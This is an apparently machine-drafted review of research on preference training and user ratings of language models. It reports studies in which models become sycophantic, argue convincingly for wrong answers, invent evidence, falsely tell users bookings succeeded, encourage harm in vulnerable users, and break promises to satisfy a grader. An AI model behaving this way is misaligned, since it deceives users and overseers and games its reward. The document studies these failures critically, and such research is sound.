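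Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. InstructGPT used a penalty for moving away from the starting model as a safeguard, but this penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, though this result may depend on the training settings.

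Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimisation in these methods too. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, fitted Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

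More preference data improves models, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on how much improvement the data can support. The limit grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If the number of comparisons is the limiting factor and improvement is proportional to √log M, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million increases the improvement by only 41%. Letting K grow much faster than log M brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation.

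The predicted dependence on M fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. It fitted a little less closely when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than its flatness. The noise was of a relatively harmless kind that is more common on close pairs but doesn't favour any type of answer. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues gave their simulated rater a bias towards agreement, so their results can't show what such a bias does.

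### What preference data rewards

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for that bias in real choices. They first showed that five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The chatbots also praised an argument or poem more if the user claimed to like it.

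To find out whether people's choices encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, all else being equal. Using only these features, it correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

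No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. A rise from 50% to 56% equals about 0.24 on the Bradley-Terry scale, far less than the flattery bonus of 1.5 in the earlier example. These annotators seem to have mildly preferred answers that agreed with the user, but a clear advantage in accuracy could outweigh that preference.

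That estimate is an average over all kinds of requests, and the bias could be much larger when a user is wrong about something they care about. The estimate also relies on GPT-4 to judge which answers were truthful. Since nobody varied the answers experimentally, the estimated effect of agreement may partly reflect other qualities that GPT-4 wasn't asked about.

Sharma and colleagues next optimised answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a second version of the reward model by inserting a request for truthful answers into the conversation it was scoring. Best-of-N sampling produced more truthful answers with this version than with the ordinary one. The ordinary reward model could evidently detect some truthful answers that it didn't reward. However, its scores didn't reflect human judgements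 alone, because it was only partly trained on them.

These mixed results fit Shapira and colleagues' theory that the effect depends on which answer the reward model favours for each prompt. In their experiment, a model was more sycophantic overall after PPO training than before.

Their analysis also implies that training can make flattery less common under weak optimisation but more common as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose answers that correct the user always score 0.5, while 99 out of 100 flattering answers score 0 and the remaining one scores 5. A model that flatters 20% of the time before training does so 18% of the time after weak optimisation (β = 0.5), because flattery scores worse on average. At β = 1 the figure is 27%, and at β = 2 it is 95%, nearly all of it from the flattering answers that score 5. A developer who compares only average scores, or tests the model only after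 a little training, would miss this increase.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models and found statistically significant sycophancy in all of them, though the four newer models were much less sycophantic than the fifth, an older model based on DeBERTa. The bias was hard to remove with simple corrections to a model's internal activity, because the signals for agreement and quality overlapped.

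*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards another. It cites an experiment in which a language model trained to exploit a reward model's preference for length also became more sycophantic, and vice versa. Part of the link between length and score is justified, though, because a longer answer can contain more useful information. The paper adds that reward models favour confident wording regardless of how certain the answer is.

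### Sycophancy from other stages of training

Even if reward models favour agreement, a chatbot may have learned some of its sycophancy in other parts of its training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saved versions of open models from five families, ranging from base models, which have only learned to continue text, to finished chatbots. The researchers gave each version multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer.

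When a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question, it influenced every base model. A professor's claim had more effect than one from an unreliable source. This deference therefore existed before anyone had rated the models' answers, and later training only changed its strength.

When a user merely doubted an answer the model had already given, base models mostly stuck to it, but every later version abandoned its answer more often than its base model did. When the user named an alternative, most later versions gave up high-confidence answers about as readily as low-confidence ones, which looks more like compliance than a reasonable response to new evidence.

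Approval can't be the whole explanation for this behaviour either, because two of the later versions had been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, but not through preference training. However, the examples may have come from chatbots that had already learned to give in. Yao and colleagues tested only models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ.

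Their method also helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about where sycophancy comes from. Those studies usually counted how often a model changed its answer. A model that becomes more confident in its answers during training will change fewer of them, even if a user's claim influences it as much as before.

### Whether training makes errors harder to catch

Approval training might also teach a model to make its mistakes more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one task, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could read the story, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. In another task, a model wrote a program and evaluators had ten minutes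 to decide whether it worked. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

The researchers trained the question-answering model with two alternative reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments about such stories, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated evaluators, who typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

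| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% before training, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | Up 18.3 points |

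Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column includes only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, to make the comparison fair. The trained question-answering models invented evidence or quoted selectively from the story. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for.

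Wen and colleagues presented this as an unintended result of ordinary RLHF. They noted that researchers in earlier studies had deliberately induced such behaviour. For example, Sharma and colleagues had instructed a model to deceive people in the part of their study that used human judges.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute that the training was ordinary. They read the code and found that the reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so the reward models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The language model was given only the beginning of the story, because the software cut it off after roughly 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

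Under these conditions, the model can't work out the answer and gains nothing from trying. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes, with three main changes. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also let the model reason before answering, and gave both the model and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, it had started at about 52% and ended at about 50%.

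A further test kept the new model and the reasoning but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the text was missing. This weakens the critics' claim that the missing text caused all the reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) they saw in the original set-up. The critics also counted a result as reward hacking only if accuracy fell, whereas Wen and colleagues had claimed only that approval rose without a matching rise in correctness.

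The original team replied that the restrictions were a deliberate part of a realistic design. They said developers with limited computing power often shorten texts, and people under time pressure can't check a long article. They also pointed out that judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues objected that those judges had other sources of information, and that the team hadn't mentioned any of this in the paper.

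The reply is a better defense of withholding the story from the reward model than of withholding it from the language model. Raters often can't check everything, and Lang and colleagues' theory predicts problems when they can't. But the evaluators in this study had the story, so a reward model without it was a poor imitation of them. And a developer who wanted correct answers would avoid training a language model on questions about text it couldn't see. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to argue convincingly for wrong answers when its reward can't depend on the truth, but weak evidence that RLHF usually has this effect.

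The critics' evidence is also incomplete. They repeated only one of the three settings, but not the one where acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. (The reward model in that setting hadn't seen the story either.) They didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people would accept more of the improved model's remaining errors. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the prompts, but they didn't retrain the model with complete ones.

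### Training on users' clicks

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, which they consider importantly different from annotators' feedback. Carroll had earlier co-led a study of training on user feedback, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The team trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users played by other language models. In each round, the conversations with especially good or bad feedback became training data for the next version.

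In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users talked about a temptation, such as drug use or violence, and gave good ratings to answers that encouraged it. The model had already had safety training and gave appropriate advice at first, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage the behavior.

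In these experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the simulated therapy conversations so that only 2% of users did. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat everyone else properly. It could tell them apart because each conversation began with background on the user, which might suggest that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. They reported that the result didn't depend on telling the model that these users were gullible.

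So a large majority of sensible raters may not protect the rest. In the earlier college admissions example, low-income students lost out because RLHF pooled their feedback with everyone else's. Here, the model could identify the minority and learn to treat them differently, and the other 98% of the feedback did little to prevent it.

Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem. Trained models often scored about the same as before, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference. Mixing in safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded and learned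 to talk them out of booking instead.

All the users were simulated, so the study can't show how many real people give such feedback. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings, in which users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, was unrealistic. They argue only that a small minority of real users might plausibly respond like this. The experiment does show that a fairly simple training method can produce a model that finds and exploits such users if they exist. OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025 partly on real users' clicks.

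Training on annotators' feedback should be less prone to this kind of targeting than training on users' feedback. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. It often has a good deal of information about a user, from the conversation or a stored memory of earlier ones.

Users may also be more biased towards agreement than annotators are. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. An independent annotator may know that a belief stated in the prompt is false, while the user who holds it does not. None of the studies described here tested this by having users and annotators judge the same answers.

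Some annotators are in much the same position as users. The annotators for HH-RLHF held the conversations themselves and judged the answers as they went. Williams and colleagues note that these conversations could reveal enough about an annotator for a model to adapt to that person.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can learn behaviour that wins approval without any notion of who is approving. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training can also make a model sensitive to what it believes its grader rewards. The grader was an automated program that scores code, not a person.

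Ordinary behaviour can't show whether a model follows the grader or the developer, because both lead to the same actions when the grader rewards what the developer intended. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed that tool to finish.

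The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. What the grader supposedly rewarded made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late in training.

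Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on questions of coding style that had no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across four versions of o3, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, the model's choices changed much less during training. This makes it less likely that the trend arose simply because later versions were better at absorbing the documents.

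The researchers also compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests when another research group trained it. On one question of style, the grader's supposed preferences changed the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86.

The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was weaker and less certain in two of the four main coding tests. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results, and the models sometimes failed to recall what they had learned from the documents. Still, changing only which party supposedly wanted honesty tests a model's motives more directly than reading its explanations does.

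Højmark and colleagues count a reward model as a grader, but they didn't test models' beliefs about human raters or about a reward model trained on those raters' choices. If training on human approval has a similar effect, a model might behave well in rated conversations because it expects good behaviour to get a high rating. The ratings it gets would be a poor guide to how it behaves when it doesn't expect to be rated.

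## Experiments that compare users' ratings with results

People may misjudge what a model has done for them, so their ratings can mislead even if the model behaves the same way whether or not anyone rates it. To check this, researchers record what people say about an AI system and also measure an outcome that doesn't depend on their opinion, such as how many problems they caught or how long a job took. Many also randomly assign people to different versions of the system so they can compare both measures between similar groups.

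### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. They first measured how often 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, approved of what a user had done. In one case that The Decoder describes, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The top-voted reply on Reddit was that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

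According to the paper's abstract, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", meaning 49 percentage points more, not 1.49 times as often. In the paper's main chart, the human rate for general requests for advice is 39%, and each model's bar is labeled with its difference from that rate. The difference averages 48 points, so the models affirmed users' actions about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people did. A rate 1.49 times the human one would be only 58%.

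Another set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate is 0% by design and a ratio of model to human approval would be meaningless. The models approved in 51% of these cases. They also approved of 47% of a set of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts. The 49% appears to be the average of 48%, 51% and 47%.

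The 87% excludes answers that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, and a typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. The human answers used for comparison came from writers of top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, who may be readier to criticise than a friend would be (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the paper).

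The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and another to disapprove.

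| Effect of sycophantic advice, in points on scales from 1 to 7 | Imagined conflicts, first experiment | Imagined conflicts, second experiment | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
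| Likelihood of asking the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A developer choosing between the two chatbots by any of the last three measures would have launched the flattering one. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of letters written after critical advice contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% of those written after flattering advice. The letters are the closest the study came to measuring behaviour, since participants reported their own willingness to make amends.

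Whether the flattered participants ended up worse off depends on whether they owed anyone an apology. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had judged that they did. In the real ones, Cheng and colleagues heard only the participant's side, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. But the flattering chatbot took the user's side regardless of who was at fault, so the certainty it added was not evidence that the user had behaved well.

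The study also can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. It had no neutral adviser, because people often read neutral replies as approval. If criticism makes people more willing to apologise than they would be without advice, the effect of flattery alone is smaller than the difference in the table.

One of the experiments on imagined conflicts tested whether distrust of a source protects people from its flattery. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had, although an AI system wrote all of them. People rated the advice labelled as human 0.64 points higher for quality and trusted its author's competence 0.56 points more. But the label had no significant effect on how much flattery swayed them. Stated trust was therefore a poor guide to how much the replies influenced people, as it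 was in Park and colleagues' experiment, where a confident tone reduced reports of errors but barely changed trust.

Participants often described the flattering adviser as "objective" or "fair". In the same experiment on the source of advice, flattery had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. On a questionnaire about fairness, an assistant could therefore score highest with the people whose judgement it distorts most.

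### Flattery or the absence of disagreement

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) included an ordinary assistant, which the advice experiments lacked. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. The default version had no special instructions about its manner. The "objective" version had hidden instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. Of the two flattering versions, one was told to be gently supportive and the other to put agreement before facts.

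The researchers first tested the four versions without human participants. All four answered 53–54% of ordinary knowledge questions correctly. They differed greatly on a separate set of questions about truthfulness, where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer.

They then recruited 200 people to discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, and 198 others to get feedback on two emails they had drafted. Each person used only one version of the assistant.

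| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Discussions in which the user's opinion changed | Discussions in which the user's confidence fell | Average improvement in emails, on a 0–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

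People who discussed policy with the objective version rated it lower than the default on five-point scales for satisfaction (3.76 vs. 4.41) and trust (3.73 vs. 4.26). They also found it significantly less respectful and less satisfying than either flattering version. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, and their final emails didn't differ detectably in quality.

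These results show a gap between accuracy and approval only indirectly, because the researchers measured the two in different tasks. The users who rated the assistant in policy discussions had not just seen it get a fact right or wrong, and the proposals had no correct answer. For these users, the objective version's resistance to pressure was a drawback with no obvious benefit. Its instructions may also have changed its tone, so people may have disliked how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain acknowledge both limitations.

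The finding on emails is also weak evidence that the two versions helped users equally. After adjusting for the first drafts, the researchers estimated that the objective version's users wrote final emails 0.03 points better than the default's users, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.18. Emails in the whole study improved by 0.30 points on average, so the interval includes an advantage more than half that size. Two other limitations are that an AI model graded the emails and that they were short and fairly easy to write, which left little room for good feedback to improve them.

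Users rated the default version no worse than the flattering ones, but it was already agreeable. On one test of opinions, it agreed with the user 71.7% of the time, while a model unaffected by the user's views would do so about 50% of the time. Its ratings for satisfaction and trust were also well above 4 out of 5, so they had little room to rise. People in this study seem to have given lower ratings for disagreement but not higher ratings for added flattery. The same could be true of the advice experiments, which compared the flattering adviser only with a critical one.

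This makes it hard for a developer to use ratings to justify correcting a model that is already agreeable, perhaps because annotators' choices favoured agreement. The ratings would probably drop if the model became more candid, even though they might not improve if it became more flattering.

Users of the objective version were more likely than users of the default to become less sure of their opinion, but the differences among the four versions fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Losing some confidence in an opinion about a contested policy may be a sensible response to a good counterargument. It may also be one reason people found the conversation less satisfying.

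### Developers' estimates of their own speed

In these experiments, people judged an assistant. Researchers have also asked people to estimate their own performance with AI and compared the estimates with their measured performance.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

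The developers' tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown would be far from the 20% speedup the developers estimated after the study. They had expected a 24% speedup beforehand, so their experience during the study barely changed their estimate.

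The developers' mistake is understandable. Each did only about 15 tasks, roughly half of them without AI, and software tasks vary greatly in length, so a 19% difference in the average would be hard to notice. When they used AI on a task, they also couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without it.

The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and another 47 developers were an estimated 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower), though both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

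METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people choosier. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while they waited, so they had trouble judging how long any one task took. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only weak evidence of how much.

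The trials therefore give no good measure of how well developers judge the current tools. Developers may still be able to tell which tasks suit AI, even if they misjudge how much time it saves. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the second experiment, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially.

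In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR had expected this gap, because people may use AI for jobs that would otherwise not have been worth doing. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days but adds little to the project.

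The survey's answers were only moderately consistent. Two questions asked about value in different ways and should have produced roughly the same answer, but didn't. METR also reviewed the seven people who gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. It could examine public work by only two of them, and judged that both had overstated the increase in value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been better calibrated, they may have over-corrected, or AI may have been less useful for their work.

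None of this shows how much of the reported threefold speedup is real. Surveys have generally given higher estimates than experiments, but most of the experiments tested older, weaker tools. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic.

### Why easier work can seem better

When people can't see what would have happened otherwise, they may judge by how the work felt. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant designed to make writing take more effort. They asked 297 people to write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid working.

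For the first brief, about half the participants used an ordinary chat window next to a document. The others had to fill in a series of panels before the model drafted anything, stating who the reader was, what the brief should achieve, and which arguments and objections it should cover. These panels are the "scaffolds" of the title. Everyone wrote the second brief without them.

An AI judge scored the briefs from 1 to 4. Those written with scaffolds scored 0.09 points higher, a modest improvement of about 0.3 standard deviations. But their writers rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale, felt less in control, and reported a heavier mental load (4.7 out of 10, compared with 4.0). On the second brief, when nobody had the panels, the group that had used them before still scored higher, though by less, and the two groups' reported mental loads no longer differed significantly.

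People who rated a subset of the briefs found a much larger advantage for scaffolds than the AI judge did, 0.44 points on the first brief compared with 0.07 for the same texts. The human raters saw the original layout, in which the scaffolded briefs had more headings, while the judge saw only plain text, so some of the advantage that people perceived may have come from better presentation.

Kewenig and colleagues connect the low ratings with research on learning. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that make studying feel harder but improve learning. In one experiment the paper cites, students learned more from classes that made them work actively but felt they had learned less. In other research, fluent lecturers gave students a stronger impression of learning without improving their test scores. In both cases, students judged how much they had learned by how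 easy the lesson was to follow.

AI assistance could easily produce the same mistake. People notice the effort it saves immediately, but they need some expertise and another brief for comparison to judge a brief's quality. AI-written text also tends to read smoothly whether or not the argument is sound. Ease could also have misled the METR developers if waiting for a model to write code felt less tiring than writing it themselves, but the trial didn't establish that this was the cause.

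Although the best briefs earned a cash bonus, 40% of participants copied much of the task description into the chat for their second brief. If the panels had been optional, many participants would probably have skipped them and not learned that they helped.

A low helpfulness rating may still be reasonable. People with the panels spent an average of 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others. Someone could correctly notice that their brief was slightly better but decide that the improvement wasn't worth 12 more minutes. The ratings would mislead a developer who used them to decide which tool produces better work, but they might accurately reflect which tool people would rather use.

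The scaffolds may also have helped people remember their work. Among those who answered a follow-up survey three days later, 65% of the scaffolded group could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the other group. Just over half the participants didn't reply, so the size of this benefit is very uncertain. Participants rated the assistant straight after using it, so their ratings couldn't have taken any such benefit into account.

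### Ratings that agree with results

In some experiments, people do prefer the assistant that helps them more. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 people supervised four simulated delivery drones. They watched a grid of 24 changing numbers, such as battery levels and wind speeds, and clicked any that became critical. Before each scene of about 17 seconds, they got a briefing on some of the problems to come.

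A voice assistant also gave warnings, but didn't have time to mention everything. One version described problems in full, in the order they arose, and beeped instead when it ran out of capacity. The other took account of what the briefing had covered. If a participant already expected trouble with drone 3's battery, it might say only "battery low", which left more time for problems the participant didn't expect.

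People with the second assistant caught 85.8% of the problems, compared with 78.5% for those with the first, and they didn't do so by clicking more indiscriminately. They rated their assistant helpful in 92.9% of scenes, compared with 83.8% for the first group. Each participant used only one assistant and didn't know another existed. Participants never saw a score, so their opinions must have come from the task itself.

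The match between ratings and performance had limits. After each scene, participants reported which readings they believed had become critical, and the better assistant's users were no more accurate overall. Their higher ratings reflected the help they got in catching problems during the scene, not how well they understood the situation afterwards. Someone who had to hand over to a colleague would need that understanding too. The comparison is also between groups, so it doesn't show that the participants who gave the highest ratings caught the most problems.

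An experiment on factual questions had more mixed results. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared AI answers, some true and some false. In four of the five groups, the system declined to answer two or four questions, sometimes with a brief reason.

People were more satisfied with true answers than with false ones, by about 0.75 points on a five-point scale. They were much less satisfied with refusals, which scored about 1.5 points below false answers, judging by the reported averages. A model trained on these ratings alone would score higher by guessing than by refusing to answer, even if every guess were wrong.

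Nahar and colleagues emphasise that people preferred false answers to refusals despite recognising that the false answers were less accurate. That is true on average, but many participants probably didn't realise that these answers were false. Perceived accuracy averaged 3.5 out of 5 over all the answers, and true answers scored about 0.8 higher than false ones, so the average false answer scored about 3.1, slightly above the middle of the scale. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people knowingly prefer a falsehood to no answer.

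Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.2 to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but had no significant effect when they were twice as common. Ratings of the system as a whole didn't differ significantly between the groups. A developer who asked for a rating after every answer would therefore see that refusals sharply lowered ratings, but one who asked only at the end would not.

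The researchers also found that people didn't consider a system's answers more accurate when it sometimes declined to answer. They interpret this as a failure to recognise caution as a sign of care. But participants were right not to assume that refusals made the remaining answers more reliable, because in every group exactly half of the answers the system gave were false.

### What people can see before they rate

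The drone task made it unusually easy to tell good help from bad. Within seconds of a warning, participants could see whether a number on the screen had become critical. They could also tell when an alert repeated something they already knew, or when a beep gave no clue where to look. Both problems were more common with the weaker assistant, and its ratings fell during the session while the better assistant's stayed steady.

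In the other experiments, people gave ratings without seeing the result that mattered. Participants discussing a quarrel didn't find out how the other person would have responded to an apology. Those who read false answers weren't told the truth until afterwards, if at all, and would have suffered no harm from believing them. The people writing briefs saw only their own briefs.

Even with quick feedback, people can misjudge an AI's effect if they have nothing to compare it with. The METR developers recorded the time they spent on each task but were still wrong about AI's effect. The drone supervisors had no comparison either, but they could judge many individual alerts without seeing the alternative assistant, because a warning that identifies an unexpected problem is useful whatever another assistant might have done.

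The difference between these studies may also depend on how pleasant the better option was to use. Where ratings and results diverged, the option with the better result usually criticised people, declined to answer, or made them do more work. The better drone assistant did none of these things, and although its users had to work out what a short alert referred to, they didn't report that the task was more mentally demanding or frustrating. People may have rated it accurately because they could see that it helped, or simply because it was no less pleasant to use.

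To separate these explanations, researchers would need to keep the answers the same and vary what people learned before rating them. They could tell half the participants which answers were false, or show half the writers a stronger brief for comparison. If ratings then moved closer to the results, the main problem would be missing information. If people still gave lower ratings to refusals and criticism they knew were justified, telling them the outcome wouldn't be enough to make their ratings safe to train on.

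## Ratings from deployed products and public leaderboards

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes usually care whether its answer is right, and they sometimes rate it after finding out. Participants in experiments can rarely find out before they rate. Products also collect more ratings than any laboratory could.

Users decide which conversations to rate, and most never rate any. Outside A/B tests, nobody randomly assigns users to different kinds of answers. A high rating may therefore reflect the person, the topic or the mood of the conversation as much as the quality of the answer.

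### Who leaves feedback

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports that only 34% of a real product's ratings were thumbs-up, although 83% of its users were satisfied. A gap of this size would arise if dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating. Morandi and Viswanathan take the figures from an earlier filing about their own method, so the example is only weak evidence of how large the gap usually is.

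Their simulation shows why the gap is hard to correct. They treated GPT-4's scores for a public dataset of answers as the truth, then simulated users who clicked more often on some topics and when dissatisfied. The plain average of the clicks differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on how uneven the clicking was.

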